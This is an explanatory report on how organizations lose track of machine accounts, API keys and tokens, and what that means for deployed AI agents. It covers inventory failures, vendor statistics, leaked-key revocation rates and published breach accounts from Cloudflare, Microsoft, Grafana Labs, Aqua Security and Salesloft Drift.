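# Non-human identity sprawl and the risk of losing track of deployed AI agents

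## What is a non-human identity, and how does an organization lose track of one?

A non-human identity is an account or credential that software, not a person, uses to access a computer system. The program that backs up a company's database each night has one, and so does the script that fetches exchange rates for its finance department. Security standards call for an inventory that lists each identity's owner, purpose and permissions. In practice, identities go missing from these inventories or stay on them long after anyone knows what they are for. Companies now also run AI agents, which use the same kinds of accounts and keys to reach data and tools. A company that loses track of its machine accounts may therefore also lose track of which agents it is running.

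### Accounts, credentials and programs

A service account is an account with its own permissions that someone creates for a program to run under. According to Google Cloud's guide to managing service accounts, each one on its platform is identified by an email address, has no password, and belongs to a project rather than the staff directory. For example, an expenses application might run under an account called vm-travelexpenses that has permission to open the folder of receipts.

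The program still has to show that it has the right to use the account, which it does by presenting a credential. The simplest kind is the API key, a string of characters that the program sends with each request. For example, a web shop sends its key to a courier firm's system to book a delivery. Anyone who has the string can use it. In SE Radio's 2026 podcast interview *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management*, McDaniel, who works for the security vendor GitGuardian, says that an API key both identifies the caller and determines what the caller may do, and that by default it does not expire. A key with no expiry date is a long-lived credential, meaning that it works until someone revokes it.

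An OAuth token carries permission that someone else has granted. For example, when an employee clicks "allow", a scheduling application receives a token for reading her calendar. These permissions tend to be broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a permission such as "email.send" covers sending mail in general, without specifying the recipient or the task.

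A certificate is a signed file that ties a name to a public key. A program proves that the name is its own by using the matching private key, which it keeps secret. For example, a payroll server might present a certificate before the bank's server accepts its connection. With workload identity, the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity. A cloud platform might identify a newly started program as the invoice service and issue it a token that is valid for one hour. That token is a short-lived credential, which expires automatically, usually within minutes or hours, so the developer has no permanent key to copy.

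People in the field often use "identity" for any of three things: the actor (the running program), the identity it acts under, and the credential that proves that identity. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, distinguishes the three. It defines a workload as a piece of software with a purpose. A workload may have many instances running at once, some lasting a fraction of a second and others months or years, and all of them can share one identifier.

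Unrelated programs can share an identity. Google Cloud warns against giving several applications the same service account, partly because its audit logs record the account's name and not the application's. One program may also have several identities, holding a certificate to get through a network gateway, a separate token for the service behind it, and any API keys its developer has added for outside suppliers.

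Some non-human identities are inseparable from the credential that authenticates them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2024), an industry body, gives the examples of storage access keys and API keys for online software such as Snowflake. A company that searches only its directory of accounts can miss these identities. Published totals of "non-human identities" also need careful reading, because the numbers of keys, accounts and running programs can differ widely within one company.

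### The life of one service account

Suppose a furniture retailer's finance director wants daily sales figures on a dashboard by Monday, and a developer, Lena, has the weekend to make it work. She creates a service account named sales-sync, which requires nobody's approval. In the SE Radio interview, McDaniel says that "pretty much every developer on earth" has enough access to make API keys. Google's platform also creates some service accounts automatically when a customer first enables certain services.

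Lena does not yet know which tables the script will read, so she gives sales-sync the Editor role, which allows it to read and change everything in the project. She plans to narrow its access later. The script has to run on a server in the retailer's own building, where the cloud platform cannot verify its identity, so she creates a key for the account and pastes it into the code. Google Cloud recommends avoiding such keys wherever possible, because anyone who has one can act as the account. The dashboard works on Monday. A month later, a colleague on the warehouse team copies the script, including the key, to produce a stock report.

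In spring Lena moves to another department. The personnel system records the move and adjusts her own account that day, but not sales-sync. The following year finance buys a different dashboard and switches off the old server. By the time Lena leaves the company, the only program still using the account is the warehouse copy, and the colleague who made it has never thought about whose key it contains. The account is now an orphaned identity, which means it still works but has no current owner.

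Improper offboarding is the first entry on the list of non-human identity risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025), a revision of that entry, separates three situations, and sales-sync comes close to fitting all of them. The account is orphaned because its owner left. It will be stale once the warehouse stops running its report and nothing needs the account any more. Lena is a "partially offboarded employee" in the revision's terms, because the retailer closed her personal account but she has seen the key and may have kept a copy, which would still let her in. A formal handover might not have helped much. In one of the revision's examples, a new team takes over a developer's application without realizing that it relies on an access key.

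The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Layoff Aftershock No One Talks About* (2025) describes how mass layoffs multiply such cases. When staff leave, their API keys, automation tokens and service accounts remain, often embedded in several systems.

### Why creation outruns deletion

When an employee joins, moves or leaves, the personnel department records it, if only to get the pay right, and that record usually triggers a change to the person's account, such as closing it when they leave. Much of this is automatic. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that SCIM, the standard protocol for the job, synchronizes access rights with personnel systems. The US standards agency NIST also tells organizations, in a control called AC-2, to align account management with staff termination and transfer. *Deterministic Temporal Reconciliation for Effective-Dated Identity Lifecycle Events* (2026)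 uses this control to show why errors in processing those events matter.

No department has a reason to record when a program is no longer needed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* describes applications that people forget about as soon as the task is done. Google Cloud advises treating a service account as part of the application or machine it serves, and disabling the account when that application or machine is retired. This works well when each account serves exactly one application. At the furniture retailer, somebody following this advice could have disabled sales-sync along with the old dashboard server, and the warehouse would have had no stock report the next morning.

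Under NIST's AC-2, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, organizations should also disable accounts that have expired, violate policy, no longer belong to a user, or have been inactive for a set period. Most of these criteria probably wouldn't apply to sales-sync. Lena set no expiry date, the account never belonged to a user, and the warehouse script logs in every night. The account's sweeping permissions may well violate policy, but someone would have to review them to find out.

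Suppose an administrator does find the sales-sync account. The logs show that it read the sales tables last night, but not who was behind it, because according to Google Cloud there is no reliable way to tell who used a key to authenticate as an account. If she revokes the key, she might halt something the business depends on, and everyone would soon know it was her decision. Leaving it active carries a small chance of a later break-in, which nobody is likely to trace back to her. She therefore has a reason to leave it active even when revoking it would be better for the company.

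Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* recommends disabling the account first to see whether anything still needs it, and deleting it only afterwards. An administrator can re-enable a disabled account with its permissions intact, whereas a new account created under a deleted account's name starts with none of them. It is hard to know how long to wait. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security controls, tells organizations to disable or delete accounts after 45 days without activity, and Google Cloud counts a service account as dormant after 180 days. An account that a year-end closing job uses only in January would look abandoned for months under either rule.

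### Four ways an inventory fails

CIS requires organizations to keep an inventory of service accounts that lists at least each account's owning department, purpose and review date. They must also check at least quarterly that every active account is authorized. An inventory can fall short of these requirements in four ways.

| Failure | How it would look for sales-sync | What follows |
|---|---|---|
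| Never listed | Lena made the account over a weekend and told no one | Nobody reviews it, and anyone investigating odd activity starts from nothing |
| Listed without an owner | Lena has left, and nobody has replaced her name on the entry | A reviewer has no one to ask whether the account is still necessary |
| Listed but no longer existing | Someone deleted the account and left the entry in place | The list overstates what the company runs, and a new account with the same name can pass for the old one |
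| Listed with wrong permissions | The entry reads "views sales tables", but the account can change the whole project | The company underestimates what a thief could do with the key |

The permissions on an entry can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Google Cloud observes that service accounts tend to gain access as developers add features to the applications that use them, and that people forget to revoke access that is no longer needed. An account in one project may also have permission to impersonate an account in a second project, and through it one in a third, so no single entry would show everything the account can access.

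Coverage is the share of existing identities that the inventory lists. Suppose the retailer's inventory has 200 entries, 50 of them for accounts that no longer exist, and its systems hold 300 live accounts. Coverage is 150 out of 300, or 50 percent. Dividing all 200 entries by 300 would overstate it as 67 percent. An entry still counts toward coverage if its owner is missing or its permissions are wrong, though such errors can make it nearly useless.

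To measure an inventory's coverage, an organization needs a second source to compare it with. CIS's procedure is to identify every system that manages service accounts, pull the current accounts from each, and compare them with the inventory. This test is useful because service accounts are, according to CIS, "sometimes not known about" until an audit. But it depends on a separate inventory of the systems that manage accounts, so it misses accounts in any system the organization has forgotten. CIS's "completeness" scores are a weaker guide to coverage because they count only how many of the required fields the listed accounts have. An inventory that omits half the accounts can therefore get a perfect score.

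### AI agents and sub-agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can choose actions and carry them out with tools. For example, a customer-support agent that receives a complaint might look up the order, read the refund policy, decide on a refund and issue it through the payment system. A parent agent can start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task, such as searching the policy documents.

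An AI agent, like an ordinary program, is separate from the identity it acts under and the credential it uses. The support agent is the actor. It may use its own service account, an account that several agents share, or a token that belongs to the employee who started it. In the last two cases, even a complete list of accounts would not identify every agent. Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agent" for one that can call tools although the organization has never registered it, and note that the systems it contacts may receive only a generic key. The wider term "unlisted agent" covers any running or restartable agent missing from the responsible organization's inventory, including one that somebody stopped last month and could restart with its old credentials. Unlike a generic key, an agent identifier (a label or cryptographic proof) would tie actions to a particular agent and to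 the party answerable for it.

Proposals for managing agents draw heavily on existing practice. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls for formal processes to create each agent, give it permissions and retire it, and describes experimental work on extending SCIM to agents. Surapani and colleagues propose that each agent's registration include its permitted tools and its right to create sub-agents. They expect revocation to be harder than closing a departing employee's account, with triggers ranging from the end of a task to a change of model.

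All of this requires organizations to do for agents what the retailer did not do for sales-sync. Machine accounts have existed for much longer than agents, so their record is the natural basis for a forecast. But that record may not be a guide to AI agents, which choose their own actions and can start further programs to help them, and so could go missing at a different rate and for different reasons.

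## How fast do organizations lose track of machine identities?

No published study appears to have followed an organization's inventory for several years to see how quickly it becomes outdated. Researchers have instead counted machine identities, measured the age of their keys, and tested how long leaked keys keep working. The closest available estimate of a rate comes from keys that leaked onto the public internet in 2022. Their owners had revoked about 30 percent of them by January 2025, and revoked only about 9 percent of the rest over the following year. At that pace, owners would take more than seven years to revoke half of the remaining keys. However, none of these figures distinguishes keys that owners still need from keys they have forgotten.

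### Why the machine-to-human ratios disagree

Security companies usually describe the problem by the number of machine identities for each human one. Veza (2025), which sells software for managing access, calculated 17 to 1 from its customers' systems. CyberArk's annual survey gave 82 to 1 in 2025, and the next edition, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), gave 109 to 1. Cabra, in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*, reports 144 to 1 from research by the security firm Entro. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on governing machine identities, cites 20 to 1 from the analyst firm ESG and describes research in this area as having "converged on a consistent picture". The figures do agree that machine identities outnumber human ones, but the highest ratio is more than eight times the lowest.

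Sysdig (2025), a cloud security company, announced the most extreme ratio of machine to human identities, 40,000 to 1, but it is probably a mistake. Quinn's *Machine Identities Now Outnumber Humans 40,000 to 1* gives averages from the same research of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organization, or about 45 to 1. The announced ratio looks like the number of service accounts, not divided by the number of users. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) uses the milder wording "up to 40,000x", which might describe a single customer with almost no user accounts.

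| Source | Machine identities per human identity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Veza, 2025 | 17 | Data from customers' systems |
| ESG | 20 | Survey |
| Sysdig, 2025 | About 45, from its averages | Customers' cloud accounts |
| CyberArk, 2025 | 82 | Survey of 2,600 security decision-makers |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | 109 | Survey of 2,930 security leaders |
| Entro, 2025 | 144 | 27 million non-human identities in companies' systems |

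Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a machine identity. Veza includes workloads, service accounts, API keys, bots, tokens, automation tools and certificates. By that definition, the furniture retailer's sales-sync account is at least two identities, the account and its key, whereas counting only service accounts would give one. Short-lived programs can increase the total much further. Sysdig found that 60 percent of containers (packaged programs that a cloud platform starts and stops as needed) run for a minute or less. A company that gave every run its own identity could have thousands more identities than one that gave each program a single identity.

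Human users are also hard to count. According to Quinn, nearly 15 percent of the organizations in Sysdig's data had no connected user accounts, probably because staff signed in through an outside login service. Those employees are missing from the human side of the ratio. Microsoft's counting method, by contrast, inflates the human count. Security Boulevard's *Sysdig Report Details Scope of Cybersecurity Challenges* (2025) explains that the method adds a new user each time someone logs in to a new application.

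The surveys are also weak because they depend on what people believe about their own systems. A security manager's estimate of the company's service accounts can't include accounts that nobody has found. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that companies in the Palo Alto Networks survey expected machine identities to grow by 77 percent over the next year and human identities by 56 percent. Few companies plan to increase their workforce by half in a year, so the respondents were either guessing or counting something other than employees. If both forecasts came true, the ratio would rise only from 109 to about 124 machine identities per human.

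Entro took its figures from companies' systems, but its trend is puzzling as well. SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* reports that the ratio rose from 92:1 to 144:1 in a year, an increase of 56 percent. *Who Governs the Machine?* cites Entro as finding that non-human identities grew by 44 percent over the same period. If both figures describe the same companies, the number of human identities must have fallen by about 8 percent. The companies may have cut staff, but it seems more likely that Entro studied a different mix of companies in the second year.

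Most of these ratios come from firms that sell tools for managing machine identities. A large ratio helps sell those tools, and a vendor can honestly report one by defining "machine identity" broadly.

The ratio of machine identities to people is useful mainly as a measure of workload. A company with 109 machine identities per person has many more entries to keep up to date than one with 17, and may have no more administrators to do it. Even an accurate ratio doesn't show how many identities are missing from an inventory. If the furniture retailer has 300 live service accounts and 20 office staff, its ratio is 15 to 1 whether its inventory lists all 300 accounts or none. If the retailer gave each program its own account, as Google Cloud advises, the ratio would rise while its records improved.

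### The age of keys in use

The best repeated measurement from inside companies' systems is Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). Datadog, which sells monitoring software, examined the cloud accounts of thousands of its customers on the three largest platforms. It looked for identities with long-lived keys and checked how old those keys were.

On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the share of users with a key more than three years old rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026. An AWS user is an account that may belong to a person or a program. Among Google Cloud service accounts, the share rose from about 17 percent to 29 percent. Among application registrations, Microsoft's equivalent, it fell from a peak of about 17 percent in 2024 to about 13 percent in 2026.

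These are percentages of identities with at least one active key, so revoking an account's last key removes the account from the calculation. For AWS users with several active keys, Datadog considered only the oldest key.

The share of old keys can rise because companies fail to revoke keys as they age, or because they create fewer new ones. The second would be an improvement, and there are signs of it, since Datadog also found more companies moving both staff and automated software pipelines to logins that need no permanent key. An increase from 20 to 30 percent therefore doesn't prove that the number of neglected keys grew.

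In 2026, 43 percent of AWS users with keys had an oldest key from the past year, and the other 57 percent had an older one. If companies created keys at a steady rate and revoked the same fraction of them every year, 57 percent of keys would be older than one year, about 32 percent older than two and about 19 percent older than three. Datadog's figure for more than three years was 30 percent. Companies may be revoking older keys less readily than new ones, creating fewer keys than they used to, or both.

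The fall in Microsoft's figures shows that a platform's keys, taken as a group, don't inevitably get older. Datadog doesn't explain the fall. Expiry dates on keys could have caused it, but so could a change in which customers use Microsoft's cloud. Datadog's customers may also be unusual, since companies that pay for monitoring software probably watch their systems more closely than those that don't.

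An earlier edition, Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), comes closer to measuring abandonment. It reported that 60 percent of AWS users had an active key more than a year old, and that over half of those users had credentials that nobody had used for more than 90 days. The old and apparently idle group was therefore at least 30 percent of AWS users. Some of these credentials will have been kept for a yearly job, like the accounting program that runs only in January, but most probably were not. The 2026 edition gives no comparable figure for unused keys, so we can't tell whether the idle group has grown.

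### What happened to keys that leaked in 2022

Outsiders can see a company's keys only when someone publishes them by accident, usually by uploading code that contains them to a public site. Anyone who finds a leaked key can test whether it still works, and test it again a year later. Leaked keys are therefore the only large group of credentials that researchers have followed over time.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans public code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. It calls the credentials it finds "secrets". *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) covers more than 115,000 secrets that worked when GitGuardian first found them. Nearly 70 percent of those from 2022 still worked in January 2025. GitGuardian tested the 2022 secrets again a year later, and over 64 percent still worked (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026).

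These two results imply that of every 70 keys that worked in January 2025, about 64 still worked in January 2026. The yearly survival rate was therefore 64/70 = 0.914, meaning owners revoked roughly 9 percent of the keys that year. If that rate continued, the share still working after *t* years would be 0.914 to the power *t*, which would reach one half at *t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.914, or about 7.7 years.

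The half-life estimate is sensitive to rounding. If "nearly 70" and "over 64" mean 69.5 and 64.5, for example, the half-life would be more than nine years. The estimate also applies only to keys that still worked in January 2025. The whole 2022 group, including keys that owners revoked early, would reach its halfway point sooner. At a loss of 9 percent a year, the share still working would fall from 64 to 50 percent in a little under three years, toward the end of 2028, when the keys would have been public for about six years.

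This is an extrapolation from a single interval, and keys aren't revoked at a constant rate. GitGuardian's 2026 edition also gives the share of keys leaked in later years that still worked. The table assumes that GitGuardian tested every group in January 2026, the date it gives for the 2022 keys, and that leaks were spread evenly through each year.

| Year of leak | Average time since leak | Still working | Revoked |
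|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6 months | 77% | 23% |
| 2024 | 18 months | 70% | 30% |
| 2023 | 30 months | 66% | 34% |
| 2022 | 42 months | 64% | 36% |

If all four groups had behaved alike, owners would do most of their revoking early. They would have revoked about 23 percent of keys after an average of six months, and only 13 percent more over the next three years. According to an older GitGuardian figure, 90 percent of leaked secrets still worked five days after exposure, so some owners notice and act within days.

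However, owners seem to have revoked the 2023 keys somewhat faster than the 2022 keys. Nearly 70 percent of the 2022 keys still worked in January 2025, when they were about 30 months old on average, compared with 66 percent of the 2023 keys at the same age in January 2026. Because of this difference, retesting a single group gives better evidence of how fast revocation continues in later years than comparing groups in the table. Owners revoked about 9 percent of the surviving 2022 keys between the ages of 30 and 42 months, whereas the table's last two rows would suggest only 3 percent.

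New leaks are also arriving faster. GitGuardian counted about 11 million new secrets in public code in 2021 and 28.6 million in 2025, which was 34 percent more than in 2024. (The 2025 edition of its report gave a higher total for 2024, but GitGuardian has since reprocessed its older data with a better filter for false alarms.) Leaks have grown because people are publishing far more code, not because programmers have become more careless. The number of code changes on GitHub rose by 43 percent in 2025, so the average change was slightly less likely to contain a secret. Even so, each year's leaks add a larger group to the keys that nobody has yet revoked.

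### Whether leaked keys are typical

Leaked keys may seem to last longer than the keys inside a company, because many belong to students, hobbyists and other individuals who keep no inventory of them. Of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025, 54 percent had published their first code there that year, and a beginner who abandons a weekend project has little reason to revoke its key.

Publicity should have the opposite effect. GitGuardian automatically emails people whose secrets it finds, and sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025. The owner of a leaked key has therefore often had a warning and a good reason to revoke it, unlike the owner of a forgotten key on a company's internal server. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 9 percent rate could be too low or too high for companies' keys in general.

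The alerts also make it harder to interpret a surviving key. According to GitGuardian, leaked keys keep working because some organizations don't know about the leak, and others know but lack the people, procedures or urgency to replace the key. Like the administrator who found sales-sync, the organizations that know haven't lost track of the key but are afraid to touch it.

Studies in which researchers contacted the owners give some idea of how much awareness matters. Truffle Security, another firm that makes tools for finding secrets, describes one in *Leaked and Still Live*. In autumn 2025 it found more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two smaller rivals of GitHub. Some were in code up to 16 years old. The firm reported the secrets to users and service providers, but 80.9 percent still worked six months later. If secrets kept failing at that rate, about 35 percent would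 stop working within a year, compared with 9 percent of GitGuardian's older keys.

Truffle Security also found that almost 64 percent of developers had made no attempt at a fix. The most common mistake among the others was to replace the key in the current version of the code without revoking it, so anyone can still find a working key in the saved history. AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked elsewhere. GitHub runs a program that passes leaked keys to the services that issued them, so some of the revocation in GitGuardian's data may reflect the efforts of GitHub and its partners more than those of the keys' owners.

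### Measurements by academic researchers

Academics have less to gain from an alarming result. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) did the first large-scale work of this kind. They scanned new public code on GitHub for nearly six months, searched a snapshot of 13 percent of its open-source projects, and showed that accidental leaks were common.

*Keys on Doormats* (2026) searched ordinary websites, instead of code-sharing sites, for working credentials in the files that a site sends to every visitor's browser. It used nine archived snapshots of the web to see how long each credential had been there. Credentials stayed public for 12 months on average, and for 60 months at the longest. They included a large bank's AWS credentials, which gave full control over several services.

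The researchers then emailed the people responsible. The number of working credentials in their daily test fell from 1,175 before the emails to 865 two weeks later and 660 after 172 days, a total drop of 44 percent. This was a much better response than Truffle Security got, perhaps because these were live websites with someone looking after them. Many of those who responded removed the credentials from their sites without disabling them. Within two weeks, the number of credentials visible on the sites had fallen by half, but the number that worked had fallen by only about a quarter.

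The researchers tried several addresses for the owners of each of 2,435 websites, and for 767 of the sites every message bounced. They then searched by hand for contacts at the most important of these, such as hospitals and government bodies, but still reached only 71 percent of all the sites. The unreachable sites may still have owners who publish no working address. When GitGuardian studied leaked encryption keys with Google, it sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations, and fewer than 10 percent replied.

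One reply in *Keys on Doormats* shows that an owner can know about a key but be wrong about its permissions, an inventory error that key age can't reveal. The researchers contacted a developer whose firmware runs in radio transmitters for drones and toys. The developer already knew about the leaked credential and said it could only read public code. After checking, the developer found that it gave full control and revoked it.

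An earlier study, *Measuring the Leakage and Exploitability of Authentication Secrets in Super-apps* (2023), found 36,425 mini-apps with a secret in their code. Mini-apps are small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. When the researchers tried the secrets again in March 2023, those of 36,293 mini-apps (99.6 percent) still worked. The study covered only one platform and one type of secret, and most owners may not have known that theirs was visible. Still, it shows that the revocation rate can be close to zero and that GitGuardian's 9 percent does not hold everywhere.

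### What companies know about their own accounts

Some vendors have tried to measure how many accounts lack an owner. Veza compared accounts in its customers' systems with their personnel records and found 824,000 with no human owner, or 8 percent of all accounts. It classed 38 percent as dormant. Global Cyber Security Network's *Two-Thirds of Nonhuman Accounts Are Unseen and Unmanaged* gives much higher figures from the security firm Orchid Security, which reported that 40 percent of accounts were orphaned and two-thirds of nonhuman accounts were "unseen and unmanaged."

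The fivefold gap between 8 and 40 percent is probably due largely to where the two firms looked. Orchid analyzed accounts inside individual applications, and reported that 57 percent of applications bypass the company's central login system. A personnel department's automatic updates would miss accounts in those applications, and a tool that starts from the central systems would find fewer of them. Neither figure is specific to machines, because both firms calculated the orphaned share across all accounts, including those of people who had left.

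Both also describe a single point in time. If 8 percent of accounts have no owner today, those accounts might all have lost their owners in one round of layoffs last month, or steadily over ten years. Calculating a rate would require knowing when each account lost its owner.

Surveys of security staff are even weaker evidence, because the results can depend on whether leaders or practitioners answer. In a survey by ManageEngine, a software vendor, reported by CIO Influence, 80 percent of top leaders believed that their companies track dormant and orphaned machine accounts, but barely half of the practitioners, who do the daily work, confirmed it. Help Net Security describes a similar split in the Palo Alto Networks survey, where executives thought their companies limited access to what each job needs. Practitioners disagreed, because the executives were thinking mainly of human accounts.

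Survey answers about what a company does are somewhat more reliable than answers about what it knows. In Sophos' *The State of Identity Security* (2026), a survey by another security vendor, 34 percent of organizations said they regularly rotate or audit their service accounts and other non-human identities, and 11 percent said they do so continually. People rarely understate their own diligence, so it seems safe to conclude that most of these organizations fall short of the quarterly check that CIS requires. An organization that doesn't audit its accounts regularly won't know how many it has lost track of, so its answer to a survey question about that number is worth little.

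When GitHub's security team tried a new scanning tool on the company's own code several years ago, it found more than 20,000 apparent secrets in over 15,000 repositories, significantly more than it had expected. Some were false alarms, and the team had to identify which ones mattered. It cleared the whole backlog in nine months. Other companies might need much longer, since GitHub is a software company with unusual expertise in this problem, but a company can evidently clear a large backlog if it decides to work through it.

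### An old key may not be a lost one

The main problem with all these measurements is that they track how long keys persist, which is only a proxy for whether an organization has lost track of them. Suppose the furniture retailer had kept perfect records, with sales-sync listed under the warehouse colleague's name and a note that the stock report needs it. Datadog would still count its key once it was more than three years old, and if the key had leaked, GitGuardian would find it working year after year. Keeping the key that long would be poor security, but the retailer would still know whose it was and why it existed.

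Key age can also miss accounts that an organization has lost track of. The real sales-sync was missing from the inventory on the weekend Lena created it, when its key was a day old. A measure based on age can't detect an account that was never on the list, or a forgotten program that uses short-lived credentials and so never holds an old key. As companies replace permanent keys with short-lived credentials, key age could fall even if their inventories remain just as incomplete.

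Suppose a company has 1,000 keys, 300 of them more than three years old. Datadog's figure would be 30 percent whether the company no longer knew the purpose of 30 of those old keys or 250. Adding a test for recent use would help, because a company is less likely to need a key that no program has used for 90 days. But the test would miss an orphaned account that is still used daily, as sales-sync was.

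A direct study would start with every machine account that a group of companies created in a set period, such as one quarter, using records from the systems themselves rather than the inventories. Every six months, the researchers would check whether each account still existed, whether the inventory listed it, and whether its named owner still worked at the company and recognized it. This would show how many accounts were never inventoried, how many the companies lost track of later, and how quickly. It would also distinguish the old keys that a company needs from those it has forgotten.

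Vendors with access to customers' systems already hold much of the data needed to measure how fast accounts lose their owners. Veza, for example, matches accounts to personnel records. It could take the accounts that have an owner today, check them again a year later, and report what share had lost their owner and what share of those the customer had reassigned or closed. The resulting rate would still exclude systems that Veza's software isn't connected to.

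## What has happened when machine credentials were forgotten?

Intruders have used forgotten machine credentials to copy source code and read executives' email, and expired certificates have shut down online services for hours. Judging by the detailed accounts that several of the companies involved have published, a list of every credential would rarely have been enough to prevent the incident. More often the company knew the credential existed but was wrong about whether anything used it, whether an intruder had it, or what it allowed.

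### Credentials missed in a cleanup

In October 2023 intruders broke into Okta, which handles staff logins for other businesses, and obtained thousands of credentials belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Cloudflare noticed on October 18. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues) reported that a prompt response had contained the attack. Cloudflare meant to replace every leaked credential, but it left out one token and three service accounts because staff mistakenly believed they were unused, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas).

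An intruder began trying the stolen credentials on November 14. Some attempts failed, and one credential led only to an isolated system with no customer data. But the intruder used the token to reach Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker, where one of the service accounts had administrator rights. With that account, the intruder created another that looked like an ordinary employee's, then viewed 120 code repositories and downloaded 76 of them to a Cloudflare server the intruder controlled. Cloudflare could not confirm that the code had left the company, but assumed that it had.

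On November 23 the intruder added the service account to an administrator group, which set off an automatic alert. Security staff disabled the account 35 minutes later. Cloudflare had learned of the leak five weeks earlier, but the four credentials had remained valid.

The intruder reached no customer data, but Cloudflare could not be sure of that at first, and the cleanup was the company's highest priority for more than a month. Staff replaced over 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled every machine in the global network. They also returned the equipment in a new Brazilian data center to its manufacturers, although the intruder had failed to get into the data center.

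Cloudflare's staff evidently knew about the four credentials, so a fuller list would not have helped. A reliable record of when each was last used might have corrected their belief that the credentials were unused. In any case, believing a credential is unused is a good reason to revoke it. The administrator who found sales-sync hesitated because something might depend on the account, but nobody at Cloudflare thought anything depended on these four.

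Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had a similar experience in 2026. On May 11, malicious code hidden in TanStack, a set of popular programming packages, ran on its systems and leaked credentials. The company detected this the same day and replaced many tokens but missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). An earlier update from Grafana Labs (2026) explains that staff had wrongly judged that the attack had not touched one of their automated workflows.

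Starting on May 14, an intruder used the missed token to copy all of the company's code repositories, some of which held business contacts' names and email addresses. Grafana Labs found out on May 16 from a ransom demand, which it refused to pay. In this second response, it suspended all its GitHub applications instead of trying to pick out the affected ones. It also froze non-critical code changes for more than a week, scanned 1,200 repositories and audited 280 applications connected to its GitHub account. A complete list of tokens would have prevented the theft only if the company had replaced every token on it.

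At Aqua Security, the harm spread to other organizations. Aqua maintains Trivy, a free tool that checks software for security flaws. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a powerful token in late February, and the Trivy team replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some. On March 19 the attackers used the access they still had to publish a version of Trivy that stole its users' credentials. The team removed it within about three hours. Three days later the attackers published more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

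An intruder who holds thousands of stolen credentials can try them all and will find the few that still work. Cloudflare missed four out of thousands, or at most 0.2 percent. Suppose a company has to replace 3,000 credentials and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each one. On average it will miss three, and its chance of missing none is about 5 percent (0.999 to the power 3,000). For a 50 percent chance of missing none, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 4,300.

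This calculation treats each miss as an independent slip, but Cloudflare skipped all four credentials for the same reason, and Grafana Labs misjudged an entire workflow. A second reviewer who made the same assumption would have missed the same credentials. Replacing everything that might have leaked is safer than trying to judge which credentials matter.

### An old test application at Microsoft

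In November 2023 hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service got into Microsoft's corporate network, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft: Legacy account hacked by Russian APT had no MFA*. They tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid being locked out. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) reports that one password worked on an old test account that required no second login step.

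From there the hackers found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to staff mailboxes. Microsoft said the hackers had read only a very small percentage of its email accounts. But these included accounts of senior leaders and the cybersecurity and legal teams, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024). Microsoft's security team discovered the intrusion on January 12, 2024, roughly two months after it began, and traced it through the mail system's logs.

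Like sales-sync, the test application had far more access than it should have needed, and nobody had revoked that access. Microsoft does not say how old the application was or whether it was on any inventory. If it was, a reviewer who saw "test application" next to "elevated access to corporate systems" would have had good reason to investigate. So an accurate inventory would probably have prevented the email theft, if somebody had reviewed it and acted.

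Microsoft says that if the same team set up the test environment today, company policy would require the second login step. Such a policy protects old accounts only if somebody finds them and applies it to them. Microsoft now advises customers to audit the privileges of all their identities, especially those that are unknown or no longer in use.

### Stolen tokens that nobody had forgotten

The 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft affected far more organizations, although the stolen tokens were still in use and had not been forgotten. Salesloft had bought Drift, an AI chatbot for sales teams, the year before, according to The Record. Customers connected Drift to other systems, such as their client databases in Salesforce, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

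SecurityWeek reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and then took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders used these tokens between August 8 and 18 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would get them into other systems. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have lost data. The victims included security companies such as Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, according to Security Point Break's *The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer*.

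No customer could have prevented this theft with a better inventory, because the thieves could have used a Drift token even if the customer had correctly recorded its owner, purpose and permissions. Narrower permissions would have limited what they took.

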